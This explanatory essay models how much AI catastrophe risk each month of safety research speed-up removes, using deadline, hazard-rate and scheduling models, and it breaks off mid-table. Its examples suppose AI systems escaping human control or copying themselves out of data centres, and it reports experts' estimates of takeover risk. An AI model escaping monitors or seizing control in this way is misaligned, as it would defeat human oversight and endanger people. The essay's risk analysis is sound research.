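# Converting months of research acceleration into AI catastrophe risk reduction

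## What a research speed-up is and why its timing matters

AI safety research looks for techniques that keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend and limit the harm when they don't. Examples include a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users and a monitor that catches a model trying to copy itself out of a data centre. One natural way to judge a safety project is by the time it saves, such as producing a reliable monitor six months sooner than it would otherwise have existed.

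Funders and researchers want those six months to lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but the same speed-up doesn't always reduce the risk by the same amount. Six months can avert a disaster or change nothing, depending on when the monitor is ready and when somebody switches on the system it has to watch. Several simple models estimate how much risk each month of acceleration removes. They use the same few terms and rely on a claim about how research works that holds much better for some discoveries than for others.

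### Discoveries as earlier arrivals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a discovery as moving the arrival of information to an earlier date. The discovery's value is then the value of having the answer sooner, which may be far less than the value of the answer itself. By that standard, an early answer matters little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy but a great deal for AI safety, according to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the book's last chapter.

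Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. The discovery greatly influenced science, but the blog post *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* points out that Scheele's being first added little, because the world would otherwise have learned of oxygen from Priestley two years later. The post contrasts this with Richard Montague, who transformed formal semantics by bringing tools from logic into the study of meaning in language. Without Montague, linguists might have waited a long time for anyone to try this.

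Backup discoverers like Priestley are rarer than the famous examples suggest. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed attempts to count them and roughly estimated that 2–3% of academic research projects get scooped, meaning that another team independently reaches the same result. If an abandoned idea faced that chance every year, there would be a 54–67% chance that nobody had published it after twenty years. Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more people work on them. In structural biology, where a shared database records finished work before publication, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy supposes a 10% yearly chance for important work, which lowers the chance that an idea remains unpublished after twenty years to 12%.

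The premise that research mostly brings results forward is sound for techniques that many groups already want, but doubtful for an unusual insight whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Even when research only brings a result forward, it may do so by years. If the chance that someone else makes the discovery is 10% a year, the median wait is between six and seven years. Speed-ups of weeks or months occur on problems that many groups are working on. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a similar range for AI applications that could lower the risk. Where an application has obvious commercial value, a determined effort might put it only a few weeks or months ahead of the market. Where the incentives are weak or few people have thought of the application, the gain might be many months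 or even years, though Forethought finds it hard to imagine a gain of decades.

People dispute how much safety research sped up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a first step towards more ambitious safety methods, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. Christiano (2023) defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and argued in the comments that somebody was definitely going to do RLHF sooner or later. A critic replied that when ChatGPT came out, the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Both can be right, because "sooner or later" doesn't specify how much later, and we can't observe when RLHF would have arrived without Christiano. One project can also hasten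 both a safety technique and the danger. Christiano guessed, "wildly", that the same period of work brought powerful AI a few days closer.

The *speed-up* from a piece of work is how much earlier a result arrives than it would have without that work. It can be much shorter than the time the work took. If a team spends two years on a result that a rival would have reached three months after them, the speed-up is three months.

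The *finish date* is the date on which a safety technique is ready. The *deadline* is the date after which the technique can no longer prevent the catastrophe in question. People disagree about what sets the deadline, which could be a threshold in AI capability or a decision to deploy a system. The *margin* is the deadline minus the finish date. A technique is on time if its margin is zero or more.

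Suppose researchers will finish a technique in June 2030, three months after a March 2030 deadline. A one-month speed-up would still leave the technique two months late, but a four-month speed-up would make it one month early. If the deadline were December 2030, the technique would already be six months early, and neither speed-up would affect whether it was ready in time.

The same arithmetic makes Clancy's figures less of a problem. If the deadline is in five years and the next discoverer would arrive in thirty, the world would miss the deadline without the first discoverer. It therefore makes no practical difference whether the first discoverer brought the technique forward or made it possible, and the discovery can be treated as a very long speed-up.

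### A stream of benefits and a deadline

For most useful knowledge, the date of discovery matters much less than this. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay on research priorities for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observed that a solved problem usually keeps producing benefits for as long as people use the solution. A vaccine is the standard example. If a vaccine would prevent a hypothetical 20,000 deaths a month once in use, finding it a month sooner would save 20,000 more people, and finding it two months sooner would save twice as many. This holds whether the vaccine comes in 2028 or 2048, provided the disease is still killing at the same rate.

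Cotton-Barratt's worked example is nuclear fusion, with an assumed benefit of $1 trillion for each year the world has it. On that assumption, a one-month speed-up is worth about $83 billion. The calculation doesn't need to include a deadline because fusion has none.

Cotton-Barratt sets aside knowledge that has a single use, as needing a different model. The example is breaking a cypher to read one message. If the message gives the hour of an attack, a codebreaker delivers the whole benefit by finishing any time before that hour and none by finishing later.

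Some safety techniques are useful only if they are ready by a certain date. Suppose a company is about to run an AI system that will escape human control unless a working monitor stops it. A monitor that is ready the day before prevents the catastrophe, but one that is ready the day after is useless because nobody can install it any longer. Finishing the monitor a month sooner therefore prevents the catastrophe only if it would otherwise have been late by a month or less. If it would have been a year late or a year early, the extra month makes no difference.

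Forethought therefore thinks that small speed-ups could be crucial, because they could switch the order in which a dangerous capability and the protection against it arrive. For the same reason, the average speed-up is a poor measure of the benefit. A thousand vaccine projects that each gain a month produce roughly a thousand months of benefit, but if a thousand techniques must each be ready by a deadline, nearly all the value of the gained months may come from a handful of them, and nobody can identify those in advance.

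Which pattern applies depends on the kind of danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) borrows Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as that from asteroids or nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in practically every field. Protection against a state risk works like the vaccine, since each month gained removes a month of exposure. Protection against a step risk has to be in place by the time the event happens. Real AI dangers may well be a mixture, with some harm building up gradually, but the pure deadline is the simplest case and the one in which the value of a month gained is least intuitive.

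In either pattern, an early result also frees the people who would have found it later to do something else. In Cotton-Barratt's stream-of-benefits model, this seldom changes the answer by more than a factor of two. In a field racing a deadline, those people can move to the next unfinished technique, and what they gain there depends on that technique's margin.

### What catastrophe means and how likely it is

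Writers on AI risk mostly use "catastrophe" to mean an existential catastrophe: human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. The most discussed route is an AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports how Christiano defined a takeover at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. Any survivors would still have lost self-government, so a takeover can be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction.

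Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and that the risk is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hoped that governments would slow development and lower the risk, but called it exceptionally high even so. In an interview a few days later, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked for the probability over the next year alone. Christiano put it closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them much.

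Two months earlier Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, had written that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such a figure and that the percentage lends false authority to a wild claim. Shendruk is right about the data, since there is no record of past takeovers from which to count a frequency. These numbers are the judgements of informed people. Such judgements can still be reasonable, but a calculation that starts from one is no more reliable than the judgement itself.

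The figures also cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, while Christiano's are for takeover within three years or one, and the coin-flip estimate is conditional on speed. These differences are easy to miss. Shendruk's article, for example, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then restates it as "by 2030". Older estimates usually covered longer periods. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% over the whole century. Christiano's estimate for a single year is now close to that.

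Anyone who converts months of research acceleration into risk reduction has to say whether the reduction is absolute or relative. Falls from 10% to 9% and from 50% to 45% both remove a tenth of the risk, but the first is one percentage point and the second is five. Two people who agree that a technique removes a tenth of the risk can therefore differ fivefold on the absolute reduction if one starts from Hubinger's lower bound of 10% and the other from Christiano's 50%.

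Nobody knows the date of the deadline, so a model spreads the probability across possible dates. The *probability density* at a date is the probability per unit of time around it. If the density is 2% per month throughout the spring of 2029, there is a 2% chance that the deadline falls in April, and the same for May. To get a probability, you multiply the density by a length of time. The margin also has a density, and the value of a one-month speed-up depends on how high that density is just below zero, where a technique would be slightly late.

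### From work to risk

Estimating how much a research project changes risk takes several conversions, and each can introduce errors. The first is from labour spent on a technique to months of speed-up. The number of months depends on how much total effort the technique needs and how much of that effort other people are already supplying, so two years of labour can produce a speed-up of a week.

The next step is to estimate how much the months saved raise the probability that the technique is ready in time. That depends on where the deadline is likely to fall relative to the finish date, and both dates are uncertain.

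A technique that is ready on time doesn't reduce risk until somebody uses it. Developers have to hear of it, accept any added expense or loss of performance, and build it into the systems that matter. This may take more time than the research speed-up saved.

Finally, using the technique has to reduce risk. A technique removes only the part of the probability of catastrophe that comes from the failure it prevents, and only to the extent that it works. For example, a monitor that always stopped models from copying themselves out of data centres would not reduce the risk that an owner deliberately uses a model to seize power.

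## The basic deadline model

The chance that a speed-up makes an otherwise late technique ready in time depends on the probability distribution of the margin. For a gain of a few months, this chance can be calculated with one multiplication.

### From months to on-time probability

Write M for the margin in months without the extra work. A speed-up of d months makes the margin M + d, so the technique is now on time if M is −d or more. If M was already zero or more, the technique didn't need the help, so the speed-up matters only when M lies between −d and zero:

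gain in on-time probability = P(−d ≤ M < 0)

This holds for any distribution of the margin. If d is small, the probability density hardly changes between −d and zero, and the probability is roughly the width of the interval times the height of the density:

gain ≈ d × g(0)

Here g(0) is the density of the margin at zero. The formula does not include the overall chance of being late. Suppose two techniques each have a 60% chance of being late, but one would typically miss the deadline by a few months and the other by decades. A month of acceleration can then be worth far more for the first technique.

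The formula holds only if the work does not move the deadline. The essay *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* warns that research with safety benefits can also hasten the first "lethal" deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If a project brings the technique forward by three months and the deadline forward by one, d is two months.

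### A technique expected a year late

Suppose forecasters expect a technique to be ready 12 months after the deadline, with a standard deviation of 30 months for the finish date and 20 months for the deadline. In a normal distribution, about two-thirds of cases fall within one standard deviation of the average. The uncertainty about the finish date may come mostly from not knowing how much work the technique needs.

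If the errors in the two dates are independent, their squares add. The margin then has a variance of 30² + 20² = 1,300 and a standard deviation of about 36 months. For a normal curve with an average of −12, the density at zero is

g(0) = 1 / (36.06 × √(2π)) × exp(−12² / (2 × 1,300)) = 0.0111 × 0.946 = 0.0105 per month.

One month therefore raises the chance of being on time by about 1.05 percentage points, from 37% to 38%, which means it changes the outcome in about one case in 95.

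If having the technique on time lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points, the month of acceleration lowers it by 0.0105 × 0.05, or about 0.00052. That is about 520 *microdooms*, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in that probability.

All the inputs are guesses, and the 5-point figure may be the weakest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe. If the true figure is 1 point instead of 5, the month is worth about 105 microdooms.

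Engineers have made the same kind of calculation since the 1950s. The US Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) introduced PERT, a method for scheduling the thousands of steps in building a submarine-launched missile. For each step, planners estimated the earliest time it could happen and the latest time that wouldn't delay the final goal. They called the difference slack. Both times were uncertain, so planners also computed a "probability of no slack", which corresponds to the chance of a negative margin.

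In the Navy's illustrative network, the final event was expected in week 92, with a standard deviation of about six weeks, but was scheduled for week 82. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance of meeting the schedule was 5%. Moving the expected date one week earlier would have raised that chance by about 2 percentage points.

PERT planners also estimated the standard deviation of a job's duration by taking a sixth of the difference between an engineer's optimistic and pessimistic times. By that rule, a standard deviation of 30 months means the optimistic and pessimistic finish dates are 15 years apart. That is a lot of uncertainty for an engineering task, but perhaps not for an unsolved research problem.

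### Comfortably early or hopelessly late

If the standard deviations stay the same and only the expected margin changes, the value of a month rises and falls like this:

| Expected margin | Chance of being on time | Gain from one month (percentage points) | Microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 months late | 0.04% | 0.004 | 2 |
| 60 months late | 5% | 0.28 | 140 |
| 12 months late | 37% | 1.05 | 520 |
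| On the deadline | 50% | 1.11 | 550 |
| 12 months early | 63% | 1.05 | 520 |
| 60 months early | 95% | 0.28 | 140 |
| 120 months early | 99.96% | 0.004 | 2 |

Speeding up a technique by a month reduces risk as much when the technique is expected a year before the deadline as when it is expected a year after, though people may be tempted to neglect the early one. With this much uncertainty, a technique expected a year early still has a 37% chance of being late.

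Whether a technique expected to be late is worth accelerating depends on how well people know the dates. If both standard deviations were a tenth as large, at 3 and 2 months, a technique expected 12 months late would almost certainly miss the deadline, and a month of acceleration would add only 0.07 percentage points to its chance of arriving in time. For a given expected lateness, a month adds most when the standard deviation of the margin equals that lateness. If both are 12 months, it adds 2.1 points. As forecasts improve, the value of a month can therefore rise at first and then fall almost to zero.

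The Navy planners' advice agrees with the table except on late work. They recommended routine checks where the probability of no slack was well below 0.5, and close monitoring where it was near 0.5. Where it was well above 0.5, they told managers to consider moving resources or accepting lower performance. That makes sense for a missile programme, whose managers could make large changes to a late job, but a single researcher who can offer only a month would do little good on a job that late.

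### Large speed-ups

The multiplication becomes inaccurate once d is large enough for the density to change between −d and zero. The exact gain is the area under the curve over that interval. For the technique expected 12 months late, a speed-up of 24 months adds 26.1 points, slightly more than the 25.1 that the multiplication gives, because the interval includes the peak of the curve. A speed-up of 60 months adds 54 points, while the multiplication gives 63. At 120 months the multiplication gives 126 points, but the true gain is 63, because the technique already had a 37% chance and that chance can't exceed 100%.

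For a very late technique, the multiplication underestimates the benefit instead. If forecasters expect the technique 120 months late, multiplying gives 0.26 points for a 60-month speed-up, but the exact figure is 4.8. A speed-up of the full 120 months would raise the chance of success from almost zero to 50%. A funder who valued each month at the initial rate would reject them all, even though together they might be an excellent investment. The small-gain formula works better for an extra researcher in an established field than for a breakthrough that could save a decade.

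### Dates that move together

The two dates probably share some causes. If AI systems take over much of AI research, they could bring both the technique and the danger forward, while a shortage of computer chips could delay both. Part of the uncertainty then cancels when you subtract one date from the other. For a correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1, the variance of the margin is

30² + 20² − 2 × ρ × 30 × 20.

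A correlation of 0.5 lowers the variance from 1,300 to 700 and the standard deviation from 36 to about 26 months. The chance of being on time falls from 37% to 33%, because a technique that is late on average is less likely to be on time by luck. But more of the probability lies close to zero, so a month of acceleration is more likely to change whether the technique is on time. The month adds 1.36 percentage points to the chance of being on time, which reduces risk by about 680 microdooms.

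Correlation can also lower the value of a month. If forecasters expect the technique to arrive 36 months late, the same change reduces that value from 0.67 to 0.60 points, because the curve is narrower and zero is further out in its tail.

The correlation could also be negative. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition pushes developers to move both human and AI labour from safety research into capabilities. Such a race brings the deadline forward and delays the technique. With a correlation of −0.5, a month is worth 0.88 points.

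AI assistance may also speed up capabilities and safety research by different amounts. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast came from about a week's thought, and its author stresses the uncertainty. If it is right, early automation would make both dates earlier but shrink the margin. An estimate that allows for the correlation should then also use a lower expected margin, which in the example could cancel the increase from 1.05 to 1.36 points.

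### A constant chance of discovery

A normal curve suits a technique with a rough schedule. Some research problems have no schedule, and we can say only that somebody might solve them in any given year. Economists modeled this kind of uncertainty when they studied research and development (R&D) races, in which firms compete to make an invention first. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models each firm as investing a sum at the start, which gives it a random completion date. The firm's *hazard rate*, its chance of success per unit of time if it hasn't yet succeeded, stays constant. With a hazard of h per year, the chance of success within t years is 1 − e^(−ht).

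Suppose the safety field succeeds at a hazard rate of 10% a year and the deadline is exactly five years away. The chance of being on time is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. A one-month speed-up is equivalent to an extra month of search before the deadline. It helps only if the field would otherwise have reached the deadline without succeeding (61%) and then succeeds in the extra month (about 0.83%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a gain of 0.5 percentage points. If being on time removes 5 percentage points of risk, as before, the speed-up reduces risk by about 250 microdooms.

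The month is again worth little when the problem is very hard or very easy. It is worth 0.08 percentage points at a discovery hazard of 1% a year and 0.06 points at 100% a year. Its value peaks at 0.61 points when the hazard is 20% a year, which makes the average time to discovery equal to the five years available.

Constant hazards also help to convert labour into months. In Loury's model the teams search independently, so their hazards add up, and five teams at 2% a year each make up the field's 10%. Adding a sixth team at 2% for all five years raises the chance of success by about 5.8 percentage points, as much as an extra year of search by the original five.

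That assumes the other five teams carry on as before. In Loury's model, each firm invests less when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one assumption so that firms pay an initial sum and then keep paying research costs until someone succeeds. With that change, each firm spends more when it has more rivals. Neither result transfers directly, because safety teams aren't competing for a patent. But a funder who adds a sixth team should ask whether the others will move to different problems.

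The dangerous system's arrival date can also be random. Suppose it has a constant hazard of 20% a year, which puts it five years away on average. If the technique's hazard is 10% a year, Loury's formula gives the technique a one-in-three chance of coming first (10 / (10 + 20)). Speeding up the technique by a month then adds 0.56 percentage points to that chance, close to the figure for a deadline of exactly five years.

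The serious weakness of a constant hazard is that past research doesn't affect the chance of success. A team that has failed for ten years is as likely to succeed next month as a team that starts today. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objected that such models can't explain why a firm that falls behind often works harder to catch up. When the company Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, for example, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Doraszelski made the hazard depend on accumulated knowledge as well as current effort, and allowed the knowledge to decay, as it does when experienced staff leave.

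The value of a month can change a good deal if the hazard varies over time. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily to 20% a year at the five-year deadline. Its average is still 10%, so the chance of being on time is still 39%. But the value of an extra month depends on the hazard at the deadline, which is now twice as high, so the month is worth 1.0 percentage point instead of 0.5. Where safety research builds on earlier results, as most of it does, assuming a constant hazard probably undervalues acceleration near the deadline.

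### The longest path through a project

In all these calculations, d is the time saved on the finished technique, which can be less than the time saved on one of its parts. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, dealt with this problem in large engineering projects by drawing a project as a network of jobs, some of which have to wait for others. The longest chain of jobs, the critical path, sets the completion date. Jobs off that path have "float", the amount of time they can slip without delaying the project.

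Suppose a monitor for AI systems needs a set of labelled examples, which takes eight months, and software to run it in a data centre, which takes five. Two teams do these jobs at the same time, and four months of testing follow, so the project takes 12 months. The software has three months of float, meaning it could finish up to three months late without delaying the project. Finishing it two months sooner would not shorten the project. Finishing the examples two months sooner would save two months, but finishing them four months sooner would save only three, because the testers would have to wait for the software. If both jobs took eight months, both would have to be shortened to save any time. A course text, eCampusOntario's *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures*, describes this case as a project with more than one critical path.

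A month saved on one job therefore helps only if the job lies on the longest path and the margin of the whole technique is between −1 month and zero. Ordinary project managers worry mainly about the first condition, because finishing a factory sooner is usually worth something on any date.

When durations are uncertain, nobody knows in advance which path will be longest. Kelley and Walker wanted to measure how critical a job is in that case, but found the difficulties "partly philosophical and partly mathematical" and left the question open. For a technique with a deadline, a natural measure is the probability that shortening the job gets the technique finished on time when it would otherwise have been late.

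In an example from the Navy report, two parallel jobs each take 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of one month. Finishing both takes about 12.5 months on average, because the slower job sets the completion date. Planners who look only at the longest expected path miss that extra half month. Each job is equally likely to be the slower one, so saving a week on one of them brings completion forward by about half a week on average. By contrast, when a one-month job runs alongside a ten-month job, doubling the length of the shorter one delays the expected completion by only a tiny fraction of a second.

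Safety researchers rarely have a network diagram of their field. If a researcher saves a month on a component that has a 50% chance of delaying the technique in the worked example, the expected gain is about 0.5 points rather than 1.05. Work on a component that others will finish long before they need it may be worth nothing, even if the work is good.

### Blurred deadlines and partial techniques

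The model assumes a sharp deadline. The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* describes the first lethal deployment as a "hard deadline." In practice, protection might fade more gradually, because a monitor that isn't ready when a system launches might still catch it before it does much damage.

Suppose a technique gives full protection if it is ready at least six months before the nominal deadline, none if it is at least six months late, and a proportionate share in between. The value of a month of acceleration then depends on the average density over those 12 months instead of the density at a single point. In the worked example, this lowers the value from 1.05 to 1.04 points. The change is small because the dates are already uncertain by years. Even if protection faded over ten years, a month would still be worth 0.74 points.

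The sharpness of the deadline matters much more when people know the dates well. With standard deviations of 3 and 2 months, a technique expected 12 months late gains only 0.07 points from a month of acceleration if the deadline is sharp, but 0.53 points if protection fades over 12 months. A team that is certain to miss a launch date by a year should therefore find out whether late protection still helps before giving up.

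There may also be several deadlines. *Against racing to AGI* uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends a "safety range" while AI research in general advances a "capability frontier". Safety has to keep up each time the frontier advances, so a technique that is late for one system may be on time for the next. You can model this by giving each system its own margin and adding up the results. If half of the 5 points of risk comes from a system at the original deadline and half from a second system 18 months later, a month of acceleration reduces risk by about 530 microdooms, compared with 520 for a single deadline.

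The other strong assumption is that a technique works fully or not at all. *When is AI safety research harmful* lists whether safe AI is "discrete or continuous" among the questions that determine whether safety research does good. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger incrementally, so there is no single finish date.

Many techniques fall in between, with a crude version first and a better one later. Suppose the crude version removes 2.5 points of risk and arrives 18 months before the full version, which removes another 2.5. The arithmetic is the same as for two deadlines, and a month saved on both versions is again worth about 530 microdooms. The crude version has a 57% chance of being on time, so it raises the expected reduction in risk from about 1.8 to 2.3 points, but it hardly changes the value of a month saved. A month saved on only the full version is worth about 260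 microdooms.

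## When the amount of work needed is unknown

To forecast a finish date, you need some idea of how much work remains. People can estimate fairly well how much work it would take to give every child a laptop. They may not know to within a factor of ten how much it would take to develop an affordable fusion reactor, or a way to control AI systems far more capable than people. In such cases you can start from the *work requirement*, D, the total research effort needed before the technique works. The finish date is the day the field's cumulative work reaches D.

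Cotton-Barratt set out this approach in 2014 in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. It assumes that a problem is solved once a fixed but unknown amount of resources, D, has gone into it, and not solved at all before then. It ignores luck and counts a beginner's year the same as an expert's, but Cotton-Barratt expected these simplifications to make little difference. The method is meant for problems that only have to be solved once, such as proving a theorem. It isn't needed for routine work like proofreading, where past jobs are a good guide to the next one.

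### Equal chances for each doubling

Cotton-Barratt suggested a test for this kind of ignorance: no tenfold range of difficulty should seem more than about 30% likely to contain D. A simple distribution that can pass the test is the log-uniform one, in which each doubling within a range is equally likely to contain D. You choose the smallest plausible requirement, x, and the largest, y. On a logarithmic scale the distribution is a flat box of width w = ln(y/x). The chance of success by the time total work reaches z is the share of the box already covered:

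P(success by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The chance that one more unit of work solves the problem is the slope of that curve, 1/(z × w). It halves each time the total work, w, doubles.

To apply this to AI safety as a whole, suppose researchers have done 5,000 researcher-years of work so far and now do 1,500 a year, growing by 20% a year. Suppose also that D is log-uniform between 5,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. These figures are illustrative, and the range for D is a guess. The width is ln(200), or 5.30, so each doubling has a 13% chance of containing D. If the field grows smoothly, the total after t years is

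5,000 + 1,500 × (1.2^t − 1) / ln(1.2).

| Years from now | Total researcher-years | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,600 | 10% |
| 5 | 17,200 | 23% |
| 10 | 47,700 | 43% |
| 20 | 312,000 | 78% |

The chance reaches 50% after about 12 years, when the total is 71,000.

If the deadline is ten years away, a one-month speed-up adds the equivalent of a month of work at the pace the field will have reached by then, or about 780 researcher-years. This raises the chance of success by 0.31 percentage points. If having the technique on time removes 5 percentage points of risk, as in the earlier example, the speed-up reduces risk by about 150 microdooms.

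### Years of work without success

If researchers have done z units of work and would have recognised a solution, the amount of work needed, D, must be larger than z. Ruling out the values below z and spreading their probability over the remaining values raises the chance of a solution per extra unit of work to 1/(z × (ln y − ln z)).

Suppose that before anyone started, people thought D was log-uniform between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. Each tenfold range then had a 25% chance of containing D, which passes Cotton-Barratt's test, and there was a 42% chance that 5,000 researcher-years would be enough. Because 5,000 weren't enough, only the range in the whole-field example remains, and the chance of success per extra researcher-year rises by 74%.

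Each failure makes the next unit of work look more promising because the upper limit stays fixed, so the field gets closer to the point by which success is assumed to be certain. After ten more years without success, the next doubling would have a 23% chance of success rather than 13%. A researcher who had watched those ten years go by might reasonably raise the upper limit instead.

A Pareto distribution has no upper limit. Cotton-Barratt describes it as the natural choice for someone who knows almost nothing about a problem except how much work has already failed to solve it. The chance of success per extra unit of work is α/z, where z is the work done so far and a larger α makes very large requirements less likely. Each doubling of the total work has the same chance of success, however many doublings have failed. If α is 0.19, which matches the whole-field example at the start, the chance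 of success is still 10% after two years but only 35% after ten. Even after a million researcher-years, the problem would have a 37% chance of remaining unsolved. Cotton-Barratt thought an upper limit was easier to estimate than α.

Both distributions imply that the next unit of work is more likely to bring success than any later unit, which is often wrong. For example, nobody expects another $100 spent on fusion today to solve it today. Cotton-Barratt replied that this matters little for decisions, because extra work now also raises the total in later years. That reply is good if the deadline is ten years away, but weaker if it is two years away.

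Suppose instead that D is log-normal, so that its logarithm follows a normal curve and requirements near the middle of the range are the most likely. With the same median and the same spread on the logarithmic scale, and again ruling out anything below 5,000, the chance of success falls from 10% to 4.5% after two years and from 43% to 37% after ten.

### Known parts, slow methods and impossible problems

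The box also fails when people know something definite about part of the work. Suppose any solution would need another 10,000 researcher-years of routine testing. The chance of success would then be zero for more than four years, and after ten years it would be 38% instead of 43%.

People may instead know a slow method that is sure to work. If it takes 100,000 researcher-years, D can't be larger than that, and the 43% of the probability that was above 100,000 moves to exactly 100,000. This changes nothing for a ten-year deadline, because the field won't have done that much work by then. But the field's total work reaches 100,000 researcher-years just before year 14. If the deadline fell a few days before that, a one-month speed-up would raise the chance of success by more than 43 percentage points.

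Some problems may have no solution. Cotton-Barratt suggests using the model to estimate the value of working on a problem if it is solvable, then multiplying that value by the probability that it is. If the whole-field problem has an 80% chance of being solvable, the chance of success within ten years falls from 43% to 34%, and the value of a month falls by a fifth.

Failure is also evidence that a problem is impossible. After ten years without success, the 80% would fall to 70%. Cotton-Barratt thought people could mostly ignore this and use their current best estimate when deciding what to do today.

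### When to spend the money

A funder who doesn't know how much research is needed also has to decide when to pay for it. Michael Dickens modelled this choice in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* The required research spending and the date of AGI are both log-normal, and the model takes a median and standard deviation for each, along with the starting capital and the rate of return on investments. It assumes that AGI will be friendly if spending reaches the required amount before AGI arrives, and that otherwise everyone dies. Waiting lets the money grow and pay for more research in total, but AGI may arrive before the money is spent.

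Dickens searched for the spending schedule, set decade by decade over two centuries, that would maximise expected welfare after AGI arrives. Welfare was measured as the logarithm of the remaining capital, or zero if humanity goes extinct. For a median AGI date of 2050, optimal spending peaked at about 3% of capital a year. For a median ten years away, it was 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hadn't arrived. For a median a century away, it was zero for 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

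These rates are low partly because the model puts a value on leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens only minimised the chance of extinction, and the best schedule used a much larger share of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it. Dickens worried that this made the question trivial, but that version is more relevant to someone who only wants to know how research changes the risk.

Dickens called it a toy model. It assumes that all donors act together and that money turns into research instantly at any scale. Dickens was confident only that the link between short timelines and faster spending wasn't a mathematical mistake.

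When a commenter asked about labour instead of money, Dickens tried a case in which the field has 1% of the labour it needs and can increase its capacity by 20% a year through recruitment and training. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050. The field would then have no new research to use if AGI came early.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) replaces the single threshold with an S-shaped curve, so the chance of success rises gradually with preparedness. An unknown threshold leads to a similar curve, because the chance of success at any level of work is the chance that D is below that level. In the paper's model, one funder divides money between research and influence over AI developers. Returns diminish, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more new research, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's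 model it would produce twice as much.

The funder may also get a "fire alarm", a moment when it becomes clear exactly how far away AGI is and the funder can rush to spend some of the remaining money. An alarm six months before AGI that let the funder spend a tenth of the money increased the model's measure of success by 36%. An alarm a year before AGI that let the funder spend a fifth increased it by 56%.

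In their main results, which leave out the alarm, Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. With a median AGI date of 2030, the recommended rate was higher if the problem was hard (35%) than if it was easy (25%). With a 2040 median, it was lower if the problem was hard (under 10%, against 18%), because funders who saved could later pay for enough work to reach the steep part of the curve.

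Phil Trammell, an economist who had modelled the timing of philanthropic spending as a game between funders, thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond, which makes the problem much harder. Trammell also found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the relative value of spending before and after the alarm depended on the unit used to measure money.

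In the formulas, research grows with spending raised to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so switching from millions of dollars to dollars multiplies the first term by 63 and the second by only 2, although the actual spending is the same. Cook replied that this error didn't affect the main results because they assume no spending after the alarm, but accepted that the model needed corrections. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of research that other people would do anyway. They suggested an alternative model in which a funder's money only speeds up that research.

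The dates in both models now look distant to some forecasters. In November 2026, Christiano told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. In the whole-field example, a year of work has about a 5% chance of success.

### How hard people think alignment is

The range for D matters more than these refinements, and informed people disagree widely about it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes scenarios in which making AI safe ranges from very easy to impossible. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as RLHF are largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

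Anthropic expected safety research to have the most impact in the intermediate scenarios, and the box model gives the same result. Anthropic gave no figures for the work required, so the ranges below are only illustrations, based on a deadline ten years away.

| Scenario | Work requirement (researcher-years) | Chance of success | Gain from one month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
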